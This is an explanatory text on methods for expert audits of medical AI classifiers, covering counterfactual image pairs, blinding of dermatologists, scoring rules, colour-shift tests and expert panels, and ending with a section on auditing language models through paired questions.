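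The weakest generators strongly affect which photographs remain. DeGrave and colleagues measured the distance between each generator's output as a whole and real photographs, using a standard metric that is lower for more realistic sets. On the clinical photographs, the distance was 0.0088 for Smart Skin Cancer Detection's generator and between 0.0196 and 0.0236 for the other four classifiers' generators. They probably had to discard many good pairs for Smart Skin Cancer Detection because another generator had failed on the same photograph.

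The images that pass screening may also differ systematically from those it removes. In the retinal study, at the setting Ilanchezian and colleagues chose, 14% of attempts to make a diseased photograph look healthy did not change the classifier's answer, compared with 1.4% of attempts to make a healthy one look diseased. The diffusion model was worst at removing signs of advanced disease, so a threshold screen would probably remove severe cases more often than mild ones. The team also left out photographs that the classifier had originally misdiagnosed. That is reasonable for making teaching images, but an auditor would particularly want to see those cases.

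A further test in the same study shows how one screen can affect a later result. Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for diabetic damage, and were right 81% of the time on the real ones and 78% on the generated ones. The team took this as evidence that the generated signs of disease were medically meaningful. But they had used only generated photographs that at least six of the ten participants in the earlier test had taken for real. The bar was fairly low, since about 79% of images would clear it if everyone guessed, but the result still applies only to the more convincing images. An auditor can check for this skew by comparing the kept and discarded photographs on diagnosis, severity, skin tone and original score.

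A visual screen can hide the fault the audit is meant to find. Suppose an app gives higher malignancy scores to blurred photographs. A generator trained against it will learn to add blur, the dermatologists will reject the blurred images as damaged, and the app's dependence on blur will never appear in the results. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that a small, medically meaningless change that flips the diagnosis is exactly what an audit should expose. This is right for blur, glare and shadow, which are common in real photographs, but not for marks that only a generator makes, because a clinic's camera will not produce them.

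Auditors can keep the sample clean and still preserve the evidence in rejected images by recording why they rejected each one and whether it was the benign or the malignant version. If most of the images rejected for blur are malignant versions made for one classifier, and the generators for the other classifiers blur both versions equally, that classifier may be treating blur as a sign of malignancy. Auditors can test this on real photographs.

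## Blinding, randomising and recording the experts' judgements

Pairs that pass screening go to the experts for the main review. An expert who knows which classifier she is examining, or which image it called malignant, may see what she expects. In the skin-cancer audit, DeGrave and colleagues hid both facts from the dermatologists and gave them a fixed way of recording what they saw. Experts who review a language model's answers need the same protection, although written answers are harder to disguise than images.

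### The review session

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, worked separately in a browser-based program. Each reviewed 960 pairs, one per classifier for each of 192 photographs. They reviewed the pairs in sets of twenty, and each set took about half an hour.

The five classifiers' pairs appeared in shuffled order. The program placed the two versions of a mole side by side at random and called them A and B. For each pair, the dermatologist answered two questions:

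1. Which image looks more like a melanoma?
2. Which attributes differ, and in which direction? For each attribute she chose one of five options: only in A, more in A, different, more in B, or only in B.

After the session, the investigators translated A and B back into "benign" and "malignant".

The first question shows whether the dermatologists' overall impression matches the classifier's output. The audit also needs the second question because the dermatologists might agree with the classifier for different reasons. But once a dermatologist has picked image A, she may look harder for features that justify her choice, such as darker pigment in A. Since the attributes are the audit's main result, there is a good case for asking about them first, or for varying the order between sets.

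Shuffling the pairs spreads the effects of practice and fatigue about equally across all five classifiers. If the dermatologists had reviewed all of one classifier's pairs in the first week and all of another's in the last, they would have been more practised by the last week, and perhaps more tired or bored. Any resulting change in their notes would have looked like a difference between the two classifiers.

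Randomising the images' left-right positions deals with similar habits. A reviewer who can't decide which image is pinker may tend to name the one on the right. If the malignant version were always on the right, each of these guesses would count as evidence that the classifier treats pinkness as a sign of cancer.

### Free text first, then a shared list

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist typed the attributes in her own words. The investigators then pooled the notes and grouped phrases with the same meaning. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both became "Prominence of skin grooves/dermatoglyphs". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose attributes from the resulting list and type in any that were missing.

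Free text lets experts record attributes that nobody thought of in advance. A list copied from guidelines for diagnosing melanoma would probably have left out skin grooves and a pink tint across the whole photograph, because neither is an established sign of the disease. But typing is slow, and the notes are hard to count when two people use different words for the same thing. Grouping the words afterwards also loses detail, because "more skin lines" could mean a greater number of lines, while "more prominent" could mean that the same lines are deeper.

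A preset list makes the work faster and the counts comparable. It also works as a reminder, which has good and bad effects. A dermatologist may tick an attribute she would not have thought to mention, so adding an attribute to the list raises its count. An attribute she has to type into the free-text box is less likely to be recorded. The list also makes the two dermatologists less independent, because it reminds each of them of what the other noticed.

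Starting with free text and then switching to a list is a sensible compromise, and the shuffling makes it safer. On average, each classifier contributed about 20 of the first 100 pairs, so the switch should have affected all five similarly. An auditor can check how much the list mattered by comparing how often each attribute appears before and after the switch. It is best to finish grouping the phrases before anyone reveals which classifier each pair came from. Otherwise, the effect on a particular classifier's results could influence a decision to merge two phrases.

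Neither method helps with a pattern that the dermatologists cannot put into words. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns that only an AI model would use.

### From notes to scores

The investigators calculated a score for each combination of classifier, attribute and direction:

s̄(c, a, d) = Σ s(e, c, a, d, i) / (number of pairs × number of experts)

Here s is 1 if expert e noted that attribute a differed in direction d in classifier c's version of pair i, and 0 if not. The sum runs over all pairs and both experts, so the score is the share of judgements of a classifier's pairs in which an expert noted the attribute in that direction. "Only in the benign image" and "more in the benign image" both count as the benign direction, and the malignant direction is defined the same way. An attribute is "predominant" in one direction if its share there is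 more than twice its share in the other.

Suppose two dermatologists each judge 100 pairs for one classifier, which gives 200 judgements. If they record a pinker background in the benign image 60 times and in the malignant image 20 times, the shares are 0.30 and 0.10. Since 0.30 is more than twice 0.10, the pink background is predominant in the benign images, and the auditor concludes that pinkness tends to push this classifier towards a benign result. The table compares this example with two others.

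| "Pinker" in the benign image | "Pinker" in the malignant image | Shares of 200 judgements | Predominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0.30 and 0.10 | Benign |
| 80 | 40 | 0.40 and 0.20 | Neither |
| 3 | 1 | 0.015 and 0.005 | Benign |

The second row could arise from guessing. Suppose the dermatologists clearly saw a difference in 60 cases, 50 in the benign direction and 10 in the malignant, and guessed in another 60. Because the sides were random, the guesses split evenly, 30 each way. The totals are then 80 and 40, and the strong pattern in the first 60 cases no longer passes the test. Guessing can therefore hide a real direction, even though randomising the sides stops it from creating a false one.

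The third row shows a weakness of the rule, which sets no minimum number of notes. If the direction of each note were decided by a coin toss, four notes would produce a predominant direction about 63% of the time. With 80 notes, as in the first row, this would happen about once in 400 times, assuming the notes are independent. DeGrave and colleagues chose the factor of two to avoid emphasising small differences in frequency, which it does well for common attributes. For rare ones, the auditor should also report the number of notes.

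The score also combines the two experts' notes, so 60 notes give a score of 0.30 whether both dermatologists saw a pinker background in the same 30 pairs or one saw it in 60 pairs and the other never did. The first case would be much better evidence.

For their main chart, the investigators picked ten attributes for each of the two types of photograph. They ranked the attributes for each classifier, added up the ranks across the five classifiers, and kept the attributes with the lowest totals. This favours attributes that several classifiers use. It can easily leave out an attribute that is important for only one classifier, so they also published each classifier's top attributes separately.

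### Why the share is not an effect size

A share of 0.30 for pinkness measures how often the experts noticed that attribute, not how much it changes the classifier's output or what fraction of the decision it accounts for. How often they notice an attribute depends on several things besides the classifier. The attribute has to be relevant to the photograph, since a generator cannot remove hair from hairless skin. The generator also has to be able to make the change, which is doubtful for a mole's size. Finally, the dermatologist has to see the change, so an obvious change with a small effect on the score might get more mentions than a faint one with a large effect.

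The two measures can differ widely, as the pink background shows. The dermatologists recorded it most often for a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition, where it differed in the predominant direction in 42% of pairs. But when the investigators shifted the colours of photographs by computer, the output that changed most was that of DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, which fell by 0.17 on average. The shares can suggest which attributes to test and which direction of effect to expect, but the auditor has to change an attribute and measure the output to find out how much it matters.

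### Staged unblinding for written answers

Experts who review a language model's answers often work alongside an automated judge, a second language model that grades the same answers. If the experts see its grade before deciding on their own, the two judgements are no longer independent. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* by revealing information in stages.

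Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business school cases. For each question, a program turned the instructor's solution into a rubric, which is a checklist of things a good answer should contain, and an automated judge graded each model's answer against it. To validate this process, three people with experience of grading business cases went through seven steps:

1. Judge whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
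2. Write a rubric of at least three criteria, without seeing the model's answer.
3. Read the model's answer for the first time and mark which of these criteria it meets.
4. See the automated rubric and rate it as acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable.
5. See the automated judge's score and reasoning, and rate them in the same way.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores and say which is better, or whether they are equivalent.

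Reviewers write their criteria before reading the model's answer because someone who has just read a fluent answer may write criteria that fit it. They also give their own grade before seeing the automated one, which could influence their judgement.

The results differed greatly before and after the reveal. All three reviewers graded the same ten answers. Before they saw the automated scores, the rank correlation between those scores and their own was 0.54, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Only 40% of their scores were within ten percentage points of the automated score, and the automated scores were 6.4 points more lenient on average. After the reveal, they rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they judged the automated score equivalent to their own or preferred it. The automated judge would have looked almost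 faultless if Patel and colleagues had collected only the later ratings.

The reviewers may have had good reason to accept a score that differed from theirs. Business cases rarely have a single right answer, and the reviewers' own scores were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time. But the reviewers also saw the automated judge's reasoning, which may have persuaded some of them. The study can't separate these explanations because no reviewer saw the automated score first. Randomly assigning half of the reviewers to see it first would measure the score's influence directly. Ten answers are also too few for precise figures.

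The reviewers could read the instructor's solution throughout, and the automated rubric was based on the same solution, so some of the similarity between the human and automated rubrics came from this shared source. Using the instructor's solution this way is reasonable for a benchmark that grades answers against the instructor's standard. In an audit of reasoning, it could make reviewers too harsh on a sound argument that takes a different route, so it would be better for them to work out the problem themselves before seeing any solution.

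Auditors can adapt the same approach to written reasoning. The expert first reads the model's steps with the final answer removed and marks any that are unsound. She then sees the answer, and after that the automated judge's marks. The program saves her judgement at each stage, so the auditor can see what she changed and when. Removing the answer won't always hide it, because the last few steps often make it obvious. Still, removing it is better than showing it first, as some clinician reviews do, because a correct diagnosis may make her less critical of the steps that led to it.

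### Evidence that order, verdicts and sources affect judgement

There is little direct evidence on how the order of cases affects expert audits. DeGrave and colleagues randomised the order but did not measure its effect. The cardiologists who tried to spot generated heart images improved on a second attempt, and a dermatologist who reviews 960 pairs has far more time to learn. If the program records each pair's position in the session, an auditor can compare the judgements on early and late pairs. Because the order is random, any difference beyond chance must come from the reviewer or the change of vocabulary.

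The evidence on visible verdicts is much stronger. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through written cases with optional AI advice. Those offered advice containing planted errors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered accurate advice. Following advice that is usually right can be sensible for a physician trying to reach a diagnosis, but an auditor needs the expert's independent opinion. The trial suggests that even trained physicians have trouble setting aside a suggestion they have seen.

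An auditor has to hide the verdict from the experts as well as its source, because wrong advice can mislead them whoever they think gave it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it had.

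Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a similar pattern in research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to distrust and override advice from an algorithm. This tendency appears in roughly 75% of studies and is strongest among highly trained experts, the people auditors recruit.

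Other studies do not fit this pattern:

- In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as human. All the advice in this study was correct.
- A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), found little effect. The physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whatever source they believed it had.
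- In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), the first experiment had about 1,050 participants. They rated medical advice labelled as AI less reliable than advice labelled as human, by 0.28 standard deviations. That is a small difference. Advice labelled as the work of a human and an AI together did no better, and the label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

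Expertise might explain part of the conflict. Internal medicine faculty reading a specialist's advice are outside their own specialty, much like the less expert physicians in *Do as AI say*, who were also unaffected by the label. Attitudes may have changed too, since physicians had much more experience with AI in 2026 than in 2021. Neither explanation accounts for the higher ratings in the 2023 study.

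This inconsistency is a reason for auditors to hide the source. An auditor could correct for the effect if experts always marked AI advice down by the same amount, but not reliably when it may be negative, positive or absent. These studies also compare AI with human sources, whereas most audits compare one model with another. Experts may well have opinions about particular companies' models, and the size of that effect could be quite different.

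### Where blinding fails

Experts may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden. A physician who uses a language model every day, for example, might recognise its formatting or the phrases it often uses. An auditor can standardise the headings and bullet points, but rewriting the text itself risks changing the reasoning under review. In the skin-cancer audit, some generators made more realistic photographs than others, so a dermatologist could in principle learn to tell the generators apart without knowing which classifier each belonged to.

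It is also difficult to hide the classifier's output when the classifier does roughly what a dermatologist would do. If one version of a mole is darker and has more colours, the dermatologist can guess that the classifier rated it more malignant. She and the classifier generally agreed about which image in a pair looked more malignant, and the more closely they agreed, the less the random placement of the images concealed. If she expected background redness to go with malignancy, for instance, her guess could then influence which image she described as redder.

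The two dermatologists who annotated the pairs, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, also co-authored the study. Both helped to analyse the data and write the paper, and Daneshjou helped to conceive the study. She had also led earlier research showing that skin-cancer classifiers perform worse on darker skin. Both knew what the audit was meant to detect, and blinding could not remove that knowledge.

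An annotator who expects classifiers to rely on irrelevant features may pay extra attention to the skin around the mole, which would make the share for every background attribute too high. But she will do this for all five classifiers, because she doesn't know which one she is looking at. A finding that one classifier responds to background colour more than another is therefore fairly safe, while the overall frequency of background attributes is less so. Auditors could check for this bias by giving a sample of the pairs to outside dermatologists who don't know the hypotheses.

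Everyone who annotates counterfactual pairs knows that the two images are supposed to differ, and this alone may encourage them to keep looking until they find something. An auditor could mix in pairs in which both images were generated with the same target score, with slight random variation between them. The number of differences experts report in these pairs would give a baseline for the rest.

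### Asking reviewers to guess the source

The simplest way to test whether blinding worked is to ask the reviewers. Once a reviewer has submitted her judgement and can no longer change it, the program asks her which model produced the case and how she could tell. With five models, a reviewer who was only guessing would be right about 20% of the time, or in 40 of 200 cases. One who got 52 or more right would probably have noticed something, since luck alone would produce such a result only 2–3% of the time. For image pairs, it may be more useful to ask which version the classifier scored as malignant. The reviewer's reasons may also help the auditor find a formatting quirk or a tint and remove it before the next round.

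Experts' guesses about who wrote a text need careful interpretation. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing whether an AI or a human expert had written it. They could not tell the two apart, and they preferred the advice the AI had actually written. Yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written.

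This could mean that believing a human wrote the advice made it seem better, or equally that the clinicians liked some of the advice and assumed an expert had written it. A link between guesses and ratings therefore does not show that blinding failed. A better test is whether reviewers guess correctly more often than expected by chance. If they do, the auditor can compare the judgements of reviewers who guessed correctly with those of reviewers who did not, on the same cases.

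## What image audits found and how the findings were tested

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that all five skin-cancer classifiers they audited relied partly on signs that dermatologists use and partly on features with no clear link to cancer, such as a pink tint across the photograph. They based this on two dermatologists' notes on image pairs made from 100 dermatoscope images and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. The pink tint was the only attribute they could test by changing it directly. At Google, Lang and colleagues audited classifiers for eight other tasks and had a panel of experts discuss the results.

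### What the skin-cancer classifiers relied on

Of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. None did well at telling melanomas from harmless look-alikes in 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that were new to all five. Those photographs included more dark skin and rare conditions, and probably more hard cases, because doctors tend to biopsy lesions they are unsure about. The classifiers' ranking also changed between image sets, which suggested that they were using different clues.

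For every classifier, the dermatologists recorded darker pigment in the mole more often than any other difference, in more than half of the pairs. It pushed the output towards malignant in every case except ModelDerm on dermatoscope images. All five classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the mole, and more colours usually pushed the score towards malignant. Dermatologists use both signs. Other recognised signs affected only some of the classifiers. For example, DeepDerm and the two apps responded to an irregular mesh of pigment in dermatoscope images, and SIIM-ISIC responded most to a blue-white veil.

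The results for the surrounding skin were less consistent.

| Attribute of the surrounding skin | Direction of the effect | Possible medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Probably none; suggests lighting or camera settings |
| More hair | Usually benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant in clinical photographs | May show where on the body the mole is |
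| More visible skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, seldom noted for the others | May show body site, age or sun exposure |
| Brown spots | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | May show sun damage |
| Darker | Malignant | Unclear; could be complexion, shadow or camera settings |

Pinkness pushed DeepDerm's and Scanoma's predictions in opposite directions, so the same pinkish light could raise one classifier's estimate of risk and lower the other's. This is a reason to doubt that pinkness is a sign of disease, since a real sign should push most working classifiers the same way. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an account of the audit from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave calls associations with an image's lighting or colour spurious. DeepDerm's task was slightly different, because its developers trained it to separate malignant from benign lesions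 in general. But the other four classifiers shared the task of detecting melanoma, and several background attributes still affected their predictions differently.

Some of the doubtful attributes may be useful. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, and DeGrave cites research that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. The 2023 preprint of the audit listed no background attribute as a sign that dermatologists commonly use, but the 2024 dissertation makes an exception for brown spots. This change came from a different reading of the medical literature, since the dermatologists' notes were the same. An auditor should therefore record which attributes a classifier responds to separately from whether it should respond to them.

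Even the darker skin is hard to interpret. Sometimes only the skin at the edge of the mole was darker, which effectively made the mole larger. The generators were probably poor at changing a mole's size directly, so some notes about the background may reflect a response to size.

The pairs can also help explain individual mistakes. Scanoma called one harmless mole malignant because of its dark pigment and irregular mesh, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. It gave another false alarm partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture. An accuracy test counts the two errors equally, although a dermatologist might well have made the first but probably not the second. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the version of the photograph that it scored as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. The investigators chose these cases as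 illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each kind of error is.

### When dermatologists and classifiers agreed

For every pair, each dermatologist had also chosen the image that looked more like a melanoma. The investigators used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to compare these choices with the classifier's. Because the images were in random positions, agreeing on half the pairs gives a kappa of about 0, 80% gives 0.6, and 40% gives −0.2.

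Dermatologists and classifiers generally agreed, but on dermatoscope images ModelDerm's kappa was negative with both dermatologists. Kappa would be about 0 if a reviewer saw no meaningful difference between the images, so a clearly negative value means the dermatologist and the classifier tended to choose opposite images. Pigment explains much of this disagreement, because the dermatologists considered darker moles more suspicious, while ModelDerm scored them as more benign.

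ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on clinical photographs, not dermatoscope images. That can't fully explain the result, because SIIM-ISIC was trained without clinical photographs and still treated darker pigment in them as a sign of malignancy. The result also provides little evidence about ModelDerm's performance on clinical photographs, its intended use, but its agreement with the dermatologists was poor there too.

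Scanoma had the highest agreement with the dermatologists on both types of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. SIIM-ISIC was the most accurate on clinical photographs. DeGrave calls this curious and does not explain it. It is probably because the two measures test different things. Accuracy depends on how often the classifier diagnoses real patients correctly, while kappa here depends on whether the changes that raise its score also look like melanoma to a dermatologist. A classifier can respond to familiar signs but weigh them badly, or reach the right answer from clues that no dermatologist uses. For instance, SIIM-ISIC's output also changed with the overall darkness and colour temperature of the photograph.

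Scanoma came first on both dermatoscope images and clinical photographs, although its generator was the most realistic of the five for the former and among the least realistic for the latter. This doesn't fit the explanation that more realistic images made its pairs easier to judge. High agreement with experts is not a substitute for an accuracy test, though such a test would not have revealed how ModelDerm treats pigment.

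### The colour-shift experiment

If a classifier responds to pinkness, making a photograph pinker and changing nothing else should change its output. DeGrave and colleagues tested this on all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection, without using a generator.

1. They converted each image to CIELUV, a colour system that describes each pixel by its lightness, L\*, and two coordinates for its tint, u\* and v\*.
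2. They left L\* alone and shifted the tint of every pixel by the same amount, from (u\*, v\*) to (u\* + 20 cos θ, v\* + 20 sin θ). The angle θ sets the hue, such as pink or green. They chose the distance of 20 by eye, so that the change was visible but still plausible.
3. They converted the image back to ordinary colour and ran each classifier on it.
4. For each hue, they averaged the change in output over all the images: R(θ) = mean of [f(shifted image) − f(original image)], where f is the classifier's score.

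They also measured the average colour difference in the pairs that the dermatologists had marked as pinker. This showed which values of θ corresponded to what the dermatologists meant by pink.

DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes implied. DeepDerm's largest average change was a drop of 0.17, which would take a score of 0.60 to 0.43. That average could reflect a moderate change in most photographs or a large change in some.

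For the dissertation, DeGrave repeated the experiment with two other ways of shifting colour. The largest average changes were 0.13 and 0.18, and the conclusions did not change. The shifts resemble the white-balance correction that digital cameras apply, so a different phone or lamp could plausibly have a similar effect.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the notes because the formula changes only the tint, by a known amount, while several attributes may differ within a generated pair. It also used real images, two hundred times as many as the dermatologists saw, and did not depend on what they noticed.

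The experiment shows that the classifiers respond to an overall tint, which is how the investigators had interpreted the notes. But the dermatologists wrote that the background was pinker, and the formula recoloured the mole as well, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the surrounding skin turned pink. Shifting the colour only outside the mole's outline would test that.

### Why most attributes went untested

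The dermatologists recorded 45 attributes in the dermatoscope pairs, and pinkness was one of the few that a formula can change without altering others. Nobody has a formula for adding an irregular pigment mesh to a mole. Adding the mesh by hand or with another generator would probably alter the mole's colour and borders too.

Investigators can sometimes change the patient's skin instead of the image. DeGrave describes a study in which investigators ran a skin-cancer system on lesions before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use. The outputs showed that the system, which was approved for use in Europe, relied partly on the marks. A doctor could test the effect of hair in the same way, by photographing a mole before and after shaving the skin around it. This method needs willing patients and cannot be used for thousands of images, but it leaves little doubt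 about what changed.

The conclusions about the other attributes still depend on the generator and the dermatologists. The success with pinkness makes them somewhat more credible. But a fine pigment pattern is harder for a generator to produce and for a person to see than an even tint such as pinkness, so the method may be less reliable for such patterns.

### Eight tasks and a panel of experts

Lang and colleagues' program had already found which coordinates of the generator changed each classifier's prediction. The panel had to work out what each coordinate represented and why it might help the classifier. Its members were machine-learning engineers, social scientists, specialists in how people use technology, and a clinician, who was an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a chest radiologist for the X-rays. The clinician described the visible change, then the whole panel discussed possible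 reasons for it.

The table gives some of the attributes that Lang and colleagues reported. Each one raised the classifier's prediction for the task named.

| Task and image | AUC | Attribute | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, front of the eye | 0.87 | Spokes of clouding in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin, front of the eye | 0.79 | Fainter blood vessels | Known sign |
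| Low haemoglobin, front of the eye | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner | Clue to sex and age |
| Poor blood-sugar control, front of the eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid edge | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Smoking, retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure, retina | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Male sex, retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research; perhaps peculiar to the data |
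| Abnormality, chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Abnormality, chest X-ray | 0.97 | Unusual exposure | Clue to how ill the patient was |
| Black race, chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Unclear; not proof of a biological difference |

Finding familiar signs is a useful check on the method. Clinicians already diagnose cataracts from spokes in the lens, so a method that missed them would have been hard to trust elsewhere. The results for smoking and blood sugar deserve more caution because their classifiers reached an AUC of only about 0.7. The team wanted about 0.8 or more, to be sure there was something worth explaining.

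Eyeliner was a clear shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner was also associated with a higher prediction that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using makeup as a clue to the patient's demographic group, and said developers would have to address this before anyone considered using the model.

The paper's summary links predictions of abnormality to underexposed X-rays, but its results describe overexposed, darker images. The panel's explanation could fit either version. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, and images from these machines vary more in exposure. The classifier may therefore have learned to associate unusual exposure with illness. If so, its accuracy could fall at a hospital that uses portable machines differently.

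Sometimes the explanation lay in how a clinic had collected its data. A pale ring around the cornea, which usually thickens with age, made the model less likely to predict poor blood-sugar control. The panel had expected the reverse, because blood sugar tends to rise with age. But the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been unusually healthy. A reviewer who knew only eye anatomy would probably not have thought of this.

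The panel's explanation of the collarbone finding was less convincing. A higher collarbone on the X-ray made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because high collarbones are typical of portable X-rays and Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates. It then noted that White patients made up a larger share of the portable X-rays in this data set. That may be correct, but the panel would have had an explanation for either result. A better test would be to repeat the analysis using only X-rays from fixed machines, where the effect should shrink if the panel is right.

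### Panel discussion and separate annotation

The experts had different roles in the two audits. In the skin-cancer audit, the dermatologists' notes were the evidence that an attribute differed, so the investigators had the dermatologists work separately and counted what they wrote. In Lang and colleagues' audit, the program had already measured each coordinate's effect on the prediction, so the experts only had to name and explain the coordinates. Pooling the knowledge of a radiologist, an engineer and a social scientist helps with that.

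Discussion has drawbacks, however. Each type of image had only one clinician, so nobody could check whether another would have described the change in the same way. If the ophthalmologist had mistaken a shadow for eyeliner, the rest of the panel would have discussed makeup. A confident early suggestion can also stop others from offering their own. It would make sense to have two or three clinicians describe each attribute separately before the discussion.

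Lang and colleagues present the panel's conclusions as hypotheses and state that they did not design the method to assess causes. This caution is right for the medical claims, since nothing in the study shows that diabetes makes eyelids paler, but they are slightly more cautious than necessary about the classifiers. When the program changed one coordinate, the prediction changed, so the coordinate did affect the prediction, at least in generated images. It is still uncertain whether the coordinate represents only eyeliner, and why the classifier learned to use it. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would settle the first question. Retraining the classifier on data in which sex and age were unrelated to haemoglobin would help with the second, because the effect of eyeliner should then mostly disappear.

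### What the experts could not find

Experts can report only what they can see and describe. Classifiers can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find very difficult. DeGrave cites a study that tried to explain this ability with hand-designed features, but those features accounted for only part of the classifiers' performance. What experts notice also depends on their training. A specialist in dermatoscopy may concentrate on the classic pigment patterns, while another dermatologist would notice the surrounding skin.

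Random samples can easily miss rare features. If surgical stitches appear in 1% of photographs, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Even one or two examples would hardly stand out in the totals. An auditor who suspects that such a feature matters should collect photographs that contain it.

The audit also failed to separate skin tone from lighting. The dermatologists noted darker skin in the malignant versions most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed mostly light skin. DeGrave's brightness tests gave conflicting results. They multiplied the intensity of the light, added to the lightness value in CIELUV, or scaled lightness in a newer colour system, and the largest average changes in output were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.21, respectively. This disagreement is a reason for caution, because the colour experiment had given similar results each time. The effect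 of darkening an image on a classifier's output evidently depends on how the image is darkened.

Even a consistent result would not have settled the main question, because darkening a photograph does not turn light skin into dark skin. Photographing the same patients under several lamps and with several cameras would measure the effect of lighting, because their complexion would stay the same. The preprint had discussed the darker skin as a sign of how bias against dark-skinned patients might arise, but the dissertation is more cautious, saying that the explanation remains unclear.

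### Later audits and repairs

Later studies have increasingly tested features that the auditor names in advance. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis* (2025) examines disease classifiers that use a patient's sex, race or imaging site as a shortcut. Rahman and colleagues also named the features in advance when they tested melanoma classifiers. Such tests are easier to repeat than an expert audit, but they find only what the auditor already suspects.

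Finding a fault is only the first step towards repairing it. DeGrave and colleagues audited classifiers that other people had built or designed, and Daneshjou told Stanford HAI that the findings would give developers a chance to correct the classifiers. Lang and colleagues suggest possible repairs, such as training separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays. Their preprint adds that clinics could ask patients to remove makeup before being photographed, though patients may not want to.

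To stop the classifier relying on the pink tint, a developer could vary the colours of the training images at random, so that tint no longer predicted the diagnosis. Repeating the colour-shift experiment would show whether the classifier responded less to tint. The developer would also need to test accuracy on new patients and repeat the wider audit, because a classifier that loses one shortcut may rely more on another.

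## Comparing a language model's answers to paired questions

An auditor can make a counterfactual pair for a language model without an image generator, by typing the same question twice with one detail changed. Experts then compare the model's two answers and judge whether the change justifies any difference between them. The edit can be exact, since every other word stays the same. The result is harder to interpret than a classifier's because the output is several paragraphs of advice instead of one score.

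Suppose a man with a sprained ankle asks a language model whether he can take ibuprofen for a few days. In one pair, the second version adds that he has severe kidney disease. Ibuprofen can damage diseased kidneys further, so the model should advise against it and suggest something else, such as paracetamol. If it recommends ibuprofen both times, it has failed to account for the kidney disease. In another pair, the man is white in one version and Black in the other. His race is irrelevant to the question, so the advice should be the same. If the model approves ibuprofen for the white man but warns the Black man about misusing painkillers, race has affected its advice.

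Auditors need both kinds of pair, because a model that never changed its advice would pass every pair that varies race but fail every pair that varies kidney disease. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses both for medical questions and treats them as separate measures. Neither measure detects advice that is equally bad for both patients.

### Contrast sets and expert hunches

The idea of changing one small thing comes from linguistics, where two words that differ in a single sound form a "minimal pair". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied it to the test questions for ten language and image tasks. Researchers who knew each task well, usually its creators, made small edits to the questions that in most cases changed the right answer. A question and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, a program that analyses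 grammar has to work out what "with local US commanders" describes in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The researchers replaced "local US commanders" with "great urgency", so that the phrase described the demand instead of the talks.

Leading models of the time scored between 5 and 26 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. The grammar program got both versions right only 17% of the time. On the four tasks where the researchers also tested people, people's scores fell by 0.4 to 7 points and the models' by 5 to 15, so extra difficulty explains only part of the models' drop. Most edits took one to three minutes, though the grammar examples took about 15.

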